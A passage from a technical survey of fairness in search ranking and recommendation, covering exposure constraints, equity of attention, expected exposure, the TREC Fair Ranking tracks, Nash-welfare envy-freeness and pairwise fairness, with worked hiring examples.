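The click rule gives nearly the same answer as equal exposure because dividing a group's clicks by its relevance gives its members' average exposure, weighted by their relevance. If everyone in a group is equally relevant, this is the group's ordinary average exposure. So when employers look at two such groups equally often, clicks are already proportional to relevance. Under the proportional rule, relevance affects both exposure and the chance of a click, so the men's 4% lead in relevance becomes a lead of about 8% in clicks. Singh and Joachims present the click rule as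 a step beyond proportional exposure because it is closer to what providers earn. For groups whose members are much alike, it is also far more favourable to the less relevant group.

The proportional rule can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose again that the women's relevances are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38. The men are due 2.08 times the women's exposure, but even the list sorted by relevance gives them only 1.82 times as much, so the linear program has no solution. Singh and Joachims suggest adding items from neither group, or from the more relevant group, to widen the range of possible exposure splits. Equal exposure can always be achieved with a completely random order, but it can make the ranking much less useful to users when relevance differs widely.

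### What the names mean in law

Singh and Joachims call their three constraints demographic parity, disparate treatment and disparate impact. The last two terms come from American discrimination law. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes disparate treatment as intentionally treating someone differently because they belong to a protected class, and disparate impact as harming members of that class more than others, even through a policy that looks neutral.

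Neither constraint matches the legal concept it is named after. Singh and Joachims use "treatment" in much the same sense as in a medical trial, with showing an item as the treatment and the click as its effect. This definition does not involve intent, whereas *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) identifies discriminatory intent as the key legal question, and doubts that intent applies to the non-human parts of a system.

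In their survey, Zehlike and colleagues criticise only the "disparate impact" label, which they call misleading. They read the legal test as measuring departures from statistical parity and ignoring measured relevance, because the measurements may be biased. Click rates, however, depend partly on relevance. They would rename the click rule as another version of disparate treatment, but that term doesn't match its legal meaning either.

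Other papers use the same terms for different formulas. *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking* (2018) treats a difference in exposure as the natural meaning of disparate impact in a ranking, while Singh and Joachims call such a difference a failure of demographic parity. A claim that a system "satisfies disparate impact" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula, and it does not show whether the system would withstand a legal challenge.

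### Articles from two news sources

Singh and Joachims also tried the rules on real ratings. They sampled 25 articles about people from a dataset of news articles that readers had rated from 1 to 5. Fifteen came from one source and 10 from another, and they treated the two sources as the groups. They divided the ratings by 5 and added a little random noise to break ties.

In the sorted list, the smaller source's first article appeared at position 5. Equal exposure moved it to position 1 or 2, and the solution was almost a single fixed list, with randomness only near the top. Proportional exposure changed very little because the sorted list nearly satisfied it already. The click rule reduced DCG more than proportional exposure did, but less than equal exposure did.

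The sorted list of these articles needed correcting if each source should get equal attention, but needed almost no correction if attention should follow readers' ratings. The experiment used one small sample and no live readers, so it shows that the method works on uneven data, but not how often real news lists fail either rule.

### What one employer sees

The rules hold on average over many draws, not in any one list. The women have 15% less exposure than the men in the list headed by A, and the reverse is true in the other list. Singh and Joachims recommend tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search gets the same list. This makes the site less confusing, but a hundred searches by one firm then amount to a single draw.

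If thousands of employers run the same search, each of the two lists will go to about half of them. With ten employers, there is a 34% chance that one list goes to seven or more. If only one firm is hiring for the post, a coin toss decides who comes first, and no later searches by other employers balance the result. Someone outside the company needs many accounts to check the rule, because repeating the search from one account always returns the same list.

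Different sets of lists can produce the same table of probabilities. In the even mix, A and D share places 1 and 2 equally, B and E share places 3 and 4, and C and F share places 5 and 6. Alternating between A, D, B, E, C, F (DetGreedy's list) and D, A, E, B, F, C produces the same table, with the same average exposure and expected DCG. But each of these two lists gives one gender 25% less exposure than the other, compared with 15% for the lists in the even mix. A site that cares about single lists as well as averages therefore has to choose the lists with the smaller gap itself.

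Stability matters more where people return to the same screen every day. *FARE* (2026), a method for ordering tiles of financial content, sets a target share for each tile and adds up the distances from those targets. It also measures how far tiles move and how often the first-place tile changes, which total exposure would not show.

### Who gains inside a group

Equal average exposure between groups does not determine how exposure is divided within each group. Under the even mix, candidate A gets 2.2 times as much exposure as candidate C, although their relevances are 0.82 and 0.80. The ratio was 2.0 in the sorted list, so the fair solution slightly increases this disparity. D receives about 80% of the exposure that the women gain, while F, who was last, receives only 3%.

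This happens because, once the group totals are fixed, the program can raise DCG only by giving the best places to the best member of each group. Tossing a coin to decide whether all the men or all the women come first would also equalise the groups, with an exposure ratio of only 1.7 between A and C, but its expected DCG is 3.7986, lower than the 3.8031 of the program's solution.

Singh and Joachims acknowledge the problem and suggest adding rules for further attributes, such as race or disability, which would divide the groups more finely. In the limit, every candidate becomes a group of one, and exposure has to follow each person's own relevance. The click rule no longer works at that point, because dividing one person's clicks by their relevance leaves only their exposure. Everyone would then need the same exposure, and the list would have to be completely random.

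### Building the rule into training

The linear program corrects a finished ranking and takes the relevance scores as given. A second line of work puts the exposure rule into the training of the model that produces the scores. *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, by Zehlike and Carlos Castillo, gives two reasons for doing this. The first is that re-ranking treats the original scores as correct, and so assumes that fairness always reduces accuracy, but a model trained on biased data may be both unfair and inaccurate. The second is legal risk. In the American case *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a city abandoned promotions because of their racial outcome, and the Supreme Court found that this was disparate treatment. Zehlike and Castillo think that moving people up or down a finished list is open to similar criticism. Training with group labels does not obviously avoid that criticism, because the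 labels still influence the result.

Their method, DELTR, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{ranking error}+\gamma\cdot\max\bigl(0,\;\text{Exposure}(G_0)-\text{Exposure}(G_1)\bigr)^2$$

Here *G*₁ is the protected group, so the penalty applies only when that group gets less exposure. A larger γ puts more weight on fairness. Zehlike and colleagues describe a test on engineering students in which the protected group later got better results than other students with the same admissions scores. DELTR reduced the exposure gap there without losing accuracy. On data from law school applicants, where the groups' academic results differed, closing the gap reduced accuracy. DELTR's main limitation is that it measures exposure only by the chance of being ranked first.

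#### Policy gradients

Training on the whole list is harder because a small change in an item's score usually leaves the order unchanged and occasionally swaps two items abruptly, so there is no useful gradient to follow. Policy-gradient methods instead draw the list at random. The model's scores set the chance that each item comes first, then the chance that each remaining item comes second, and so on. During training, these methods draw lists, rate them, and adjust the model so that good lists become more likely.

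Singh and Joachims later used this approach in Fair-PG-Rank, which scores a list by its usefulness, minus a penalty when the more relevant group gets more than its proportional exposure. In one test, a feature was corrupted for the minority group, and the model relied on that feature less as the penalty was raised. Re-ranking could not have reduced the model's reliance on it.

*Fairness for Robust Learning to Rank* (Memarrast, Fathony and colleagues, 2021) compared both training methods and the linear program with a new method, which trains against an imagined opponent who picks the least favourable relevances consistent with the training data. The researchers built lists of ten people from census, criminal-risk and credit records and aimed for equal exposure. The table gives each method's NDCG at its fairest setting, followed by the remaining exposure gap.

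| Method | Census (gender) | Criminal risk (race) | Credit (gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memarrast and colleagues | 0.839, gap 0.031 | 0.789, gap 0.032 | 0.912, gap 0.029 |
| Fair-PG-Rank | 0.721, gap 0.068 | 0.696, gap 0.030 | 0.838, gap 0.031 |
| DELTR | 0.869, gap 0.155 | 0.815, gap 0.160 | 0.933, gap 0.128 |
| Re-ranking by linear program | 0.896, gap 0.149 | 0.818, gap 0.158 | 0.927, gap 0.108 |

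The advantage over Fair-PG-Rank is convincing, since on two of the datasets the gaps are nearly equal and the NDCG is much higher. The gap in the last row is puzzling, because equal exposure depends only on groups and positions, so the linear program should bring the expected gap to zero however poor its relevance estimates are. Memarrast and colleagues varied the strength of a fairness penalty for every method, but only up to 0.2 for re-ranking. This limit probably explains the remaining gap, so the table does not show that training beats re-ranking.

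#### Work from 2026

Policy gradients are noisy because the model learns from a sample of lists, and they have needed complicated custom code. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) uses one routine to estimate each item's exposure and how it changes with the scores. The fairness rule is then a separate, ordinary formula applied to those exposures, and a programmer can write it in about three lines.

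They tested the method on two web-search datasets with more than 30,000 queries each. When optimised for accuracy alone, it often trained faster than earlier methods and sometimes reached a higher NDCG (0.4812 against 0.4789 on one dataset, with 1,000 sampled lists per step). It did not meaningfully improve fairness over a simpler policy-gradient method. On the same dataset, its penalty for unequal ratios of exposure to relevance ended at 27.61, against 27.43 for the simpler method, where lower is better. These penalties compared individual documents, not groups.

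The reported results come from experiments that used an incorrect formula for the gradient. While preparing the final version of the paper, Oosterhuis and colleagues found that the formula overlooked the chance that an item is left out of the top ten. They published a corrected formula but had no time to repeat the experiments.

Another drawback of a fixed penalty is that nobody knows in advance how large it must be to reach a given gap. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, set the permitted gap directly and adjust the penalty during training, raising it while the gap is too wide and lowering it when the gap is small enough. Each training step uses only a small batch of queries, so the measured gap fluctuates, and the penalty fluctuates with it. To reduce these fluctuations, their method moves the stored penalty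 only part of the way towards each new estimate.

In the ranking experiment, the permitted exposure gap was 0.015. Ordinary training gave an NDCG@10 of 0.3944 and a gap of 0.0189, and a fixed penalty gave 0.3942 and 0.0171. The best version of the new method gave an NDCG@10 of 0.4028 and a gap of 0.0115. An older way of adjusting the penalty did almost as well, at 0.4002 and 0.0120.

Accuracy rose as the gap shrank, which supports Zehlike and Castillo's view that the two need not conflict. However, the test was easy, because ordinary training was already close to the limit and Liu and colleagues trained their own method to a stricter limit than the one they used for scoring. They also measured a smoothed exposure computed from the model's scores, which can differ from the exposure items get in the lists people see.

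## Dividing exposure between individual items over many lists

Equal exposure for groups still left candidate A with more than twice the exposure of candidate C, who is almost equally relevant. Giving each candidate exposure in proportion to relevance would close that gap, but no single list can do this. The six candidates share a total exposure of 3.305, of which A is due 0.568 and F is due 0.533. First place is worth 1, so whoever gets it receives at least 76% more than their due, and whoever comes last gets about a third less. Two equally relevant candidates also cannot share a place. A site can therefore treat individuals fairly only over a series of lists, by giving items more exposure in later lists if they received too little in earlier ones.

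### Equity of attention

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, turned this idea into a definition. Over *m* lists, each item's total attention must be proportional to its total relevance. If *a*ᵢˡ is the attention item *i* gets in list *l*, and *r*ᵢˡ is its relevance there, then for any two items 1 and 2:

$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{m}a_1^{l}}{\sum_{l=1}^{m}r_1^{l}}=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{m}a_2^{l}}{\sum_{l=1}^{m}r_2^{l}}$$

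They call this equity of amortised attention. They scale the numbers so that the attention in each list adds up to 1, and so does the relevance. A series is then fair if each item's accumulated attention *A*ᵢ equals its accumulated relevance *R*ᵢ. Unfairness is the L1 distance between the two, which means the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{unfairness}=\sum_i\left|A_i-R_i\right|$$

Suppose a rental site shows each visitor one flat. Flat X has relevance 0.6 and flat Y has 0.4. Sorting by relevance always shows X, which adds 0.8 to the total each time. The alternative is to choose whichever flat leaves the smaller total:

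| List | Total if X is shown | Total if Y is shown | Choice | Total when always showing X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | X | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | Y | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | X | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Y | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.0 | X | 4.0 |

After five visitors, X has had three views and Y two, in the ratio of their relevance. A system can reach this split exactly by keeping a record of views. Singh and Joachims's method would instead pick a flat at random for each visitor, X with probability 60% and Y with 40%, which gives the split only on average.

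For longer lists, Biega and colleagues choose each order with an integer program:

$$\min_X\;\sum_i\sum_j\left|A_i+w_j-(R_i+r_i)\right|X_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{NDCG@}k\ge\theta$$

*A*ᵢ and *R*ᵢ are the totals so far, *w*ⱼ is the attention that place *j* gets, and *r*ᵢ is the item's relevance to the current user. *X*ᵢⱼ is 1 if item *i* takes place *j* and 0 otherwise. Each place holds one item, so the solution is a single list instead of a table of probabilities. The floor θ limits the loss of quality compared with the sorted list.

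The floor applies to each list separately, so it can rule out a series of lists that is good on average. In the paper's version of NDCG, a list showing Y scores 0.62, so with a floor of 0.8 no visitor would see Y, even though the fair series above averages 0.85. The paper mentions a floor on the average as an alternative but uses the stricter per-list floor.

#### Synthetic lists and Airbnb listings

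The first tests of the program used artificial sets of 100 items. In the simplest case, every item was equally relevant and users saw only the top one. A fixed order adds 1.98 to total unfairness with every list. Rotating the items returns the total to zero after every 100 lists, without lowering ranking quality. Halfway through a rotation the total is 50, so the score depends heavily on when counting stops.

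Quality floors matter more when relevance varies. When relevance fell in equal steps down the list, the program was fairer than sorting only when the floor was below 0.8. When relevance fell exponentially, a floor of 0.5 or higher prevented any change. These results assume that only the top item gets attention. When attention was spread over five places, halving with each one, it nearly matched the exponential relevance, and any floor below 1 worked well.

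The real data were Airbnb listings in Boston (3,944), Geneva (1,728) and Hong Kong (4,529), with guests' ratings as relevance. Nearly all ratings were high, so most listings deserved almost the same attention. Biega and colleagues repeated one ranking 20,000 times per city, again with one visible place. Without a quality floor, unfairness came close to zero once per rotation, or every 1,728 lists in Geneva. With a floor, unfairness sometimes began to grow steadily, because the program considered only 100 listings at once to save computing time, and at times none of those most short of attention was good enough for first place.

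The method did better when the ranking alternated between seven kinds of rating, such as cleanliness and location. These ratings had more ties at the top. Even a floor of 1, which allows swaps only between ties, worked very well. The experiments involved no visitors, and near-equal ratings are an easy case. On a question-and-answer site, where each author appeared in only a few of about 20,000 searches, fairness took longer to reach. A provider who rarely matches a search may wait a long time to be compensated for lost exposure.

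Keeping running totals of each item's attention and relevance also requires a central record of what the system predicts each user will like. *Privacy-Preserving Fair Item Ranking* (Sun, Pentyala and colleagues, 2023) moves the reordering to the user's device. Several servers hold the totals in encrypted pieces that reveal nothing on their own. They send the device only the gap between attention and relevance for each item, with random noise added. On three real datasets, this still reduced unfairness without any further loss of ranking quality.

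### Expected exposure

If a music service adds up attention across different searches, it could make up for giving a jazz pianist too little by recommending the pianist to fans of heavy metal. A quality floor limits this but does not prevent it. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, therefore judge each search separately. They define an item's expected exposure as its average exposure over all the orders a system might show for the same search, and they require items of the same relevance grade to have the same expected exposure.

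Their target comes from an ideal system that puts higher grades first and shuffles the items within each grade. If *m* items are relevant and the rest are not, each relevant item's target is the average weight of the first *m* places. The measure is the squared distance between the exposures a system gives, ε, and the targets, ε\*:

$$\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon^*\rVert^2=\underbrace{\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2}_{\text{disparity}}-2\,\underbrace{\epsilon^{\top}\epsilon^*}_{\text{relevance}}+\lVert\epsilon^*\rVert^2$$

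Disparity is high when a few items get most of the exposure, whatever their relevance. The relevance term is high when exposure goes to the items that deserve it. The last term is the same for every system. Take two relevant items and an irrelevant one, with one visible place:

| Method | Exposures | Disparity | Relevance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same relevant item | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
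| Coin toss between the relevant items | ½, ½, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Random choice among all three | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The fixed list always shows the user something relevant, yet it scores worse than a random choice that fails to do so a third of the time. A low distance does not guarantee a useful list, so it makes sense to report the two terms separately.

The target exposure depends heavily on how relevance is graded. If an employer marks all six candidates as "qualified", each should expect an exposure of 0.551. If the site treats the six relevance scores as six grades, the target is the list sorted by relevance, and F's exposure of 0.356 against A's 1 counts as perfectly fair. Equity of attention would give them almost equal exposure in both cases.

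Randomised rankers were hard to find outside specialised research, so Diaz and colleagues built their own from 440 sets of search results and from film recommenders trained on 25 million ratings. One method, Plackett–Luce sampling, uses the scores to draw each list at random, as policy-gradient training does. The other swaps random pairs without using the scores. More randomness reduced both disparity and relevance, but at any given disparity the sampling method kept more relevance. A standard accuracy score could not distinguish the two methods because it was calculated only from the original lists, before randomisation.

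They also trained models on 10,000 web-search queries and measured the area under the curve of relevance against disparity, where higher is better. Training directly for expected exposure scored 0.238, against 0.229 for ordinary training. The gain was larger when the goal was equal exposure between groups, with a score of 0.178 against 0.112 at best. Those groups were bands of web pages with similar PageRank, a measure of how many links lead to a page, so the result is weak evidence about groups of people.

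### The TREC Fair Ranking track

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is an annual event, organised by the American standards institute NIST, where research teams run their systems on the same search tasks. Zehlike and colleagues describe TREC's Fair Ranking track, which began in 2019, as a benchmark for comparing methods. The track used repeated lists but scored groups, by adding up their members' exposure.

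*Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which teams reordered academic papers without knowing which groups of authors the organisers would compare. Each group was supposed to receive exposure in proportion to the relevance of its papers over sequences of 25,000 searches. The attention model assumed that readers often stop once they find a relevant paper, so second place received an exposure of 0.15 if the first paper was relevant and 0.5 if it was not. Random shuffling did well on fairness but came last on usefulness. The systems ranked differently on fairness when the organisers grouped authors by citation record instead of by their countries' economic development. The organisers inferred relevance from clicks, which may favour famous authors, although they wanted to counteract the effect of prestige.

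The next track adopted expected exposure. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) reports that teams ranked papers 100 times for each of 200 queries. For the 23 reordering entries, distances from the target ranged from 0.428 to 1.067. The leading entries varied the order between repetitions, and they led more because of low disparity than because of high relevance.

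In the 2021 task, systems suggested Wikipedia articles that needed work, producing 100 lists of 50 articles for each query. In *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track*, Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023) set each group's target share of exposure halfway between its share of the relevant articles and its share of the world population. For gender, they used an equal split instead of population shares. A target based only on the relevant articles would have rewarded systems for reproducing Wikipedia's existing gaps, while ignoring those articles would have meant ignoring real differences in relevance. Women are the subject of about 19% of the biographies with a recorded gender, and for a topic with that share, their target is about 34%.

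The following year's task added attributes such as occupation, the article's age and the first letter of its title. According to Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*, combining all the attributes produced more than 11 million possible groups. The published figures reveal a problem with the resulting scores. An empty list has no disparity and no relevance, so its score is just the constant term, which follows from any row of the results:

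| Entry | Disparity | Relevance | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first | 4.16 | 9.55 | 14.90 |
| 2021, third (apparently ranked by relevance alone) | 9.46 | 11.83 | 15.65 |
| 2021, last | 3.46 | 2.24 | 28.82 |
| 2021, empty list | 0 | 0 | 29.85 |
| 2022, first | 1.08 | 0.05 | 1.12 |
| 2022, last | 4.23 | 0.07 | 4.23 |
| 2022, empty list | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

In 2021, the last entry scored barely better than showing editors nothing. In 2022, showing nothing would have scored better than all eleven entries. This is probably because the target spread exposure thinly over a vast number of groups, while 20 articles can cover only a few, so almost any exposure looked excessive. Ranking the 2022 entries by disparity alone gives the same order as the final ranking. Those scores are therefore poor evidence about which system would best serve both editors and the subjects of the articles.

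### Gaps that totals hide

An item can receive the right total exposure from the wrong mix of users. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, measure this by grouping users as well as items, an idea they credit partly to Burke. They give six measures, which compare the exposure of individual items or groups of items to individual users, groups of users or all users together. For groups on both sides, with *E*ᵢⱼ for the exposure of item *j* to user *i*, *E*\*ᵢⱼ for its target and *N* for the number of pairs of groups, the measure is:

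$$\text{GG}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{U}\sum_{D}\Bigl(\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in U,\;j\in D}\bigl(E_{ij}-E^*_{ij}\bigr)\Bigr)^2$$

*U* runs over the user groups and *D* over the item groups. Averaging before squaring lets deviations inside a group cancel out, so only systematic ones remain. Shrinking the groups to single members or widening the user group to include everybody gives the other five measures from the same formula.

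In their example, two men and two women are looking for work, and all four suit each of four jobs, two well paid and two badly paid. The site shows one job at a time, so each person should see each job 25% of the time. Suppose instead that everyone sees only two of the jobs, half the time each:

| What people see | Individuals and single jobs | Gender and pay level | Everyone and pay level |
|---|---|---|---|
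| Men see the well-paid jobs, women the badly paid | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| One man and one woman see the well-paid jobs, the others the badly paid | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone sees the well-paid jobs | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

In the first row, every job gets exactly its fair total, so an employer checking the totals would find nothing wrong. The measure for individuals does not reveal the pattern either, because all three systems score the same on it. Only the measure that crosses gender with pay separates the first row from the second. If the score for individuals is zero, all the other scores are zero too, but real systems never reach zero.

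Wu and colleagues compared the measures on film ratings from 6,040 people, using 15 recommenders at seven levels of randomness. Fairness rankings of the systems under the individual measure agreed only weakly with those under the other five. They also trained a model on the sum of the individual measure and the measure that groups both users and items. This significantly improved the group score, with no significant loss on the individual score or NDCG. The item groups were film genres, and differences in which genres men and women are shown may simply reflect taste. They suggest equal exposure as a reasonable target for groups when recorded relevance is biased.

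### Envy between items

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, argue that providers care about exposure only for what it brings them. They measure an item's impact, such as its expected clicks, bookings or sales. In its simplest form, impact is the item's exposure to each user times its relevance to that user, summed over all users. They object that allocating exposure in proportion to relevance can harm the less relevant item, and that nobody has justified this rule over, say, one that uses the square of relevance.

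Their example has two users and two items, with one visible place. If the users are employers and the items are candidates G and H, employer 1 rates G at 0.8 and H at 0.3, while employer 2 rates them at 0.5 and 0.4. Total relevance is 1.3 for G and 0.7 for H, so out of two units of exposure G is due 1.3 and H is due 0.7. The employers lose least if all of H's exposure comes from employer 2, who rates H only 0.1 below G. This gives H an impact of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Showing each employer a random candidate would give H an impact of 0.35. If H had G's exposure instead, H's impact would be 1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42.

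In the economics of fair division, one party envies another if it would rather have the other's share. Saito and Joachims adopt three requirements, or axioms:

- No item would gain more impact from another item's places than from its own.
- No item has less impact than under a uniformly random order, and at least one has more.
- No other policy could give one item more impact without giving another less.

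Their remedy is to maximise the product of all the items' impacts, which economists call Nash social welfare. The product is zero if any item has zero impact, so the solution cannot leave an item with none. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which standard methods can maximise efficiently. A second version raises each item's impact to the power r^α, where r is the item's total relevance. A higher α favours the more relevant items, which also benefits users.

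| Rule | G's share of employer 1 and of employer 2 | G's impact | H's impact | Total value to employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by relevance | 100%, 100% | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 100%, 30% | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 50%, 50% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Nash welfare | 100%, 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Nash welfare, α = 1 | 100%, 9% | 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.21 |
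| Nash welfare, α = 2 | 100%, 42% | 1.01 | 0.23 | 1.24 |

Maximising Nash welfare shows each candidate to one employer. Neither candidate envies the other, and both do better than under a random order. With α = 2, H is worse off than under the proportional rule.

With one visible place, maximising Nash welfare always meets the axioms, except that no item can do better than under a random order when all users have the same tastes. With longer lists, Saito and Joachims prove that it approximately meets them if every item has enough others with similar relevance to every user, which is plausible in a large catalogue. They also construct markets in which the harm from proportional exposure grows with the size of the market. In such a market with 100 users and 100 items, the least relevant item gets at most 4% of the impact it would have under a random order.

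Simulations with 100 users, 50 items and five visible places varied how strongly users favoured the same popular items. At the strongest setting, 80% of items had at least 10% less impact under sorting than under a random order, compared with 40% under proportional exposure and almost none under Nash welfare. Users lost more under Nash welfare as popularity became more concentrated. Compared with proportional exposure, setting α = 1 reduced envy by at least 40%, and users lost at most about 4%.

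Tests on two collections of labelled documents, with documents as users and labels as items, gave broadly similar results. On one collection, α = 1 served users slightly better and spread impact more evenly than proportional exposure did, but it produced more envy. No actual providers took part, so it is unknown whether their earnings would follow the same pattern.

#### When users agree

The case for Nash welfare weakens when users want the same things. Suppose a single employer rates one candidate at 0.9 and another at 0.1, with one visible place. A candidate with less than half the exposure would envy the other, so the axioms require an even split. Maximising Nash welfare also produces an even split, which gives the employer an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0.9 from always showing the stronger candidate. Exposure proportional to the ratings would give 0.82.

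For the six candidates and one employer, maximising Nash welfare produces a completely random order. This lowers DCG by only 0.8%, because the candidates' relevances are so similar. If the women's relevances were 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38, the loss would be 9.4%. Saito and Joachims reject the individual version of the click rule because it leads to random lists, but their own rule, Nash welfare, also does so here.

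The problem extends beyond single employers. If all users agree on how many times better one item is than another, an item can envy another only for having more exposure, where exposure to users who like everything more counts for more. Avoiding envy then means giving every item equal weighted exposure, whatever its relevance. The markets in their proof are of this kind. With 100 items, the best is 100 times as relevant as the worst to every user, but the axioms would still entitle both to the same weighted exposure. A random order also sets a very high baseline for the exposure of an item that hardly anyone wants.

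The claim that the axioms remove the need to choose a link between relevance and exposure is therefore only partly right. Saito and Joachims prove that if impact is defined as exposure, freedom from envy means equal attention for all, and that weighting the comparison with α = 1 gives equity of attention. Choosing α raises the same question as choosing the link. Their approach helps most where tastes differ, as with G and H. In that example, the site gave H more impact by always showing H to employer 2, and the two employers together lost only 0.03 compared with proportional exposure.

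## Comparing ranking errors between groups of items

In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019), Beutel, Chen and colleagues at Google measured how often a recommender ranks an item the user would click below one the user would ignore, and whether this happens more often to one group's items. Their measure concerns ranking errors, whereas the exposure rules concern how much attention items get. The idea comes from equality of opportunity in classification, which compares how often a program turns down qualified people from each group.

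### Accuracy on pairs of items

Take two items that a user could see at the same moment, where the user clicks one and not the other. The ranking is right about this pair if the clicked item is higher. A group's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs the ranking gets right when the clicked item belongs to that group:

$$\text{Acc}(s)=P\bigl(\text{score}(j)>\text{score}(j')\;\big|\;j\text{ clicked},\;j'\text{ not clicked},\;j\in s,\;z_j=z\bigr)$$

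Here *s* is the group and *z* is the user's engagement after the click, such as reading time, a purchase or a rating. Pairwise fairness requires both groups to have the same accuracy at every level of *z*. Without the condition on engagement, a click on a misleading item would count as much as a click on one the user valued.

Overall accuracy compares the clicked item with any other candidate. Within-group accuracy uses only candidates from the same group, and between-group accuracy uses only candidates from the other group. Beutel and colleagues show why the split matters with two lists of six items:

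| List | Clicked item | Overall | Within-group | Between-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 | A1 | 2/5 | 0/2 | 2/3 |
| A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 | B1 | 2/5 | 2/2 | 0/3 |

The clicked item is fourth in both lists, so overall accuracy is the same. But the second list puts every B item below every A item, even though the user wanted a B item.

Suppose each employer contacts one of the six job candidates, and all six are about equally likely to be chosen. In the sorted list, every man is above every woman, so between-group accuracy is 100% for the men and zero for the women. It is 67% for the men and 33% for the women in DetGreedy's alternating list, and 50% for each in the even mix of two lists that equalised exposure. Within-group accuracy is 50% for both genders in all three cases. That is no better than chance, and the site can improve on 50% for both groups only by learning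 which employers want which candidates.

The sorted list would still score 100% and zero if the women's relevances were 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38. Between-group accuracy depends only on where the women were ranked when employers chose them, not on how often employers chose them.

### Random pairs in places two and three

Ordinary click records are a poor source of such pairs, because people rarely click what the old system ranked low and cannot click what it never showed. For a small share of requests, Beutel and colleagues therefore had the recommender pick two retrieved candidates at random and show them in positions two and three, in random order. If the user clicked one, the system recorded the pair, the click and the engagement that followed. The researchers could then check whether a ranking model gave the clicked item the higher score.

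Each item is as likely to be in place two as in place three, so position bias favours neither group. The pair is also chosen at random, so the old ranking doesn't affect which items are compared. However, some users get a worse list, and data accumulate slowly because few of these requests end in a click on either item. The definition uses only engagement with the clicked item because it is unknown how much the user would have enjoyed the other one.

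### A penalty during training

To reduce the gap, Beutel and colleagues added a term to the model's usual training loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{prediction error}+\bigl|\operatorname{Corr}(M,B)\bigr|$$

$$M=\bigl(\text{score}(j)-\text{score}(j')\bigr)(y_j-y_{j'}),\qquad B=(s_j-s_{j'})(y_j-y_{j'})$$

The click *y* and the group label *s* are each 0 or 1. *M* is therefore the margin by which the model scores the clicked item above the other item, and for a mixed pair *B* is 1 or −1, depending on the clicked item's group. The correlation is zero when the average margin is the same for both groups. The data are the random pairs, rebalanced so that each group has about half of the clicked items.

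Equal average margins do not guarantee equal accuracy. With margins of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, all three pairs are ranked correctly, while margins of 0.5, −0.1 and −0.1 have the same average but only one correct pair. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of fairness and chose the penalty because it worked well and was easy to add to a production model.

### Results on a live recommender

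They tested the penalty on a large Google recommender, for a sensitive subgroup that made up about 0.2% of items. Half of the random pairs went into training and the other half into evaluation. They did not publish the accuracies themselves, only how much higher accuracy was for the other items than for the subgroup's:

| Type of accuracy | Other items' advantage before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 8.3% | 2.5% |
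| Within-group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Between-group | 35.6% | 2.6% |

The penalty applied only to pairs with one item from each group, so the within-group gap did not shrink. Beutel and colleagues attribute that gap partly to the similarity of the subgroup's items, and the gap disappeared when they excluded pairs of near-identical items.

Part of the improvement came from ranking the other items less accurately. Their accuracy in mixed pairs fell to roughly the level seen in pairs from their own group. Most live experiments found no change in users' overall engagement, but this is weak evidence that the intervention did little harm, because changes to 0.2% of items would barely affect the total.

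The original model ranked subgroup items above other items about as often as users preferred them, but the penalised model did so considerably more often than users clicked them. Beutel and colleagues call this a reasonable trade-off for now and hope that more accurate models will ease it. This is plausible, because a model that always ranked the item the user wanted above the others would score 100% for both groups without favouring either.

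### Which errors should count

Their paper also proves that a well-calibrated model can rank groups very unfairly. A model is calibrated if, for example, users click 30% of the items it gives a 30% chance of a click. Suppose a model gives every item its group's average click rate. It is perfectly calibrated, but it always ranks the more popular group first, so between-group accuracy is 100% for one group and zero for the other. This can happen even when prediction error is equal across groups. With click rates of 70% and 30%, the mean squared error is 0.21 for both.

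Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues (2023), in *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness*, argue for a test closer to calibration. Their team at Meta compares only items from different groups that have nearly the same score for the same request. If a group's items do better with users than the slightly higher-scored items they are paired with, the model undervalues that group:

$$\text{MPC}(g)=\operatorname{mean}\bigl(y_g-y_{\text{other}}\bigr)\quad\text{over pairs with}\quad 0\le \text{score}_{\text{other}}-\text{score}_g\le\epsilon$$

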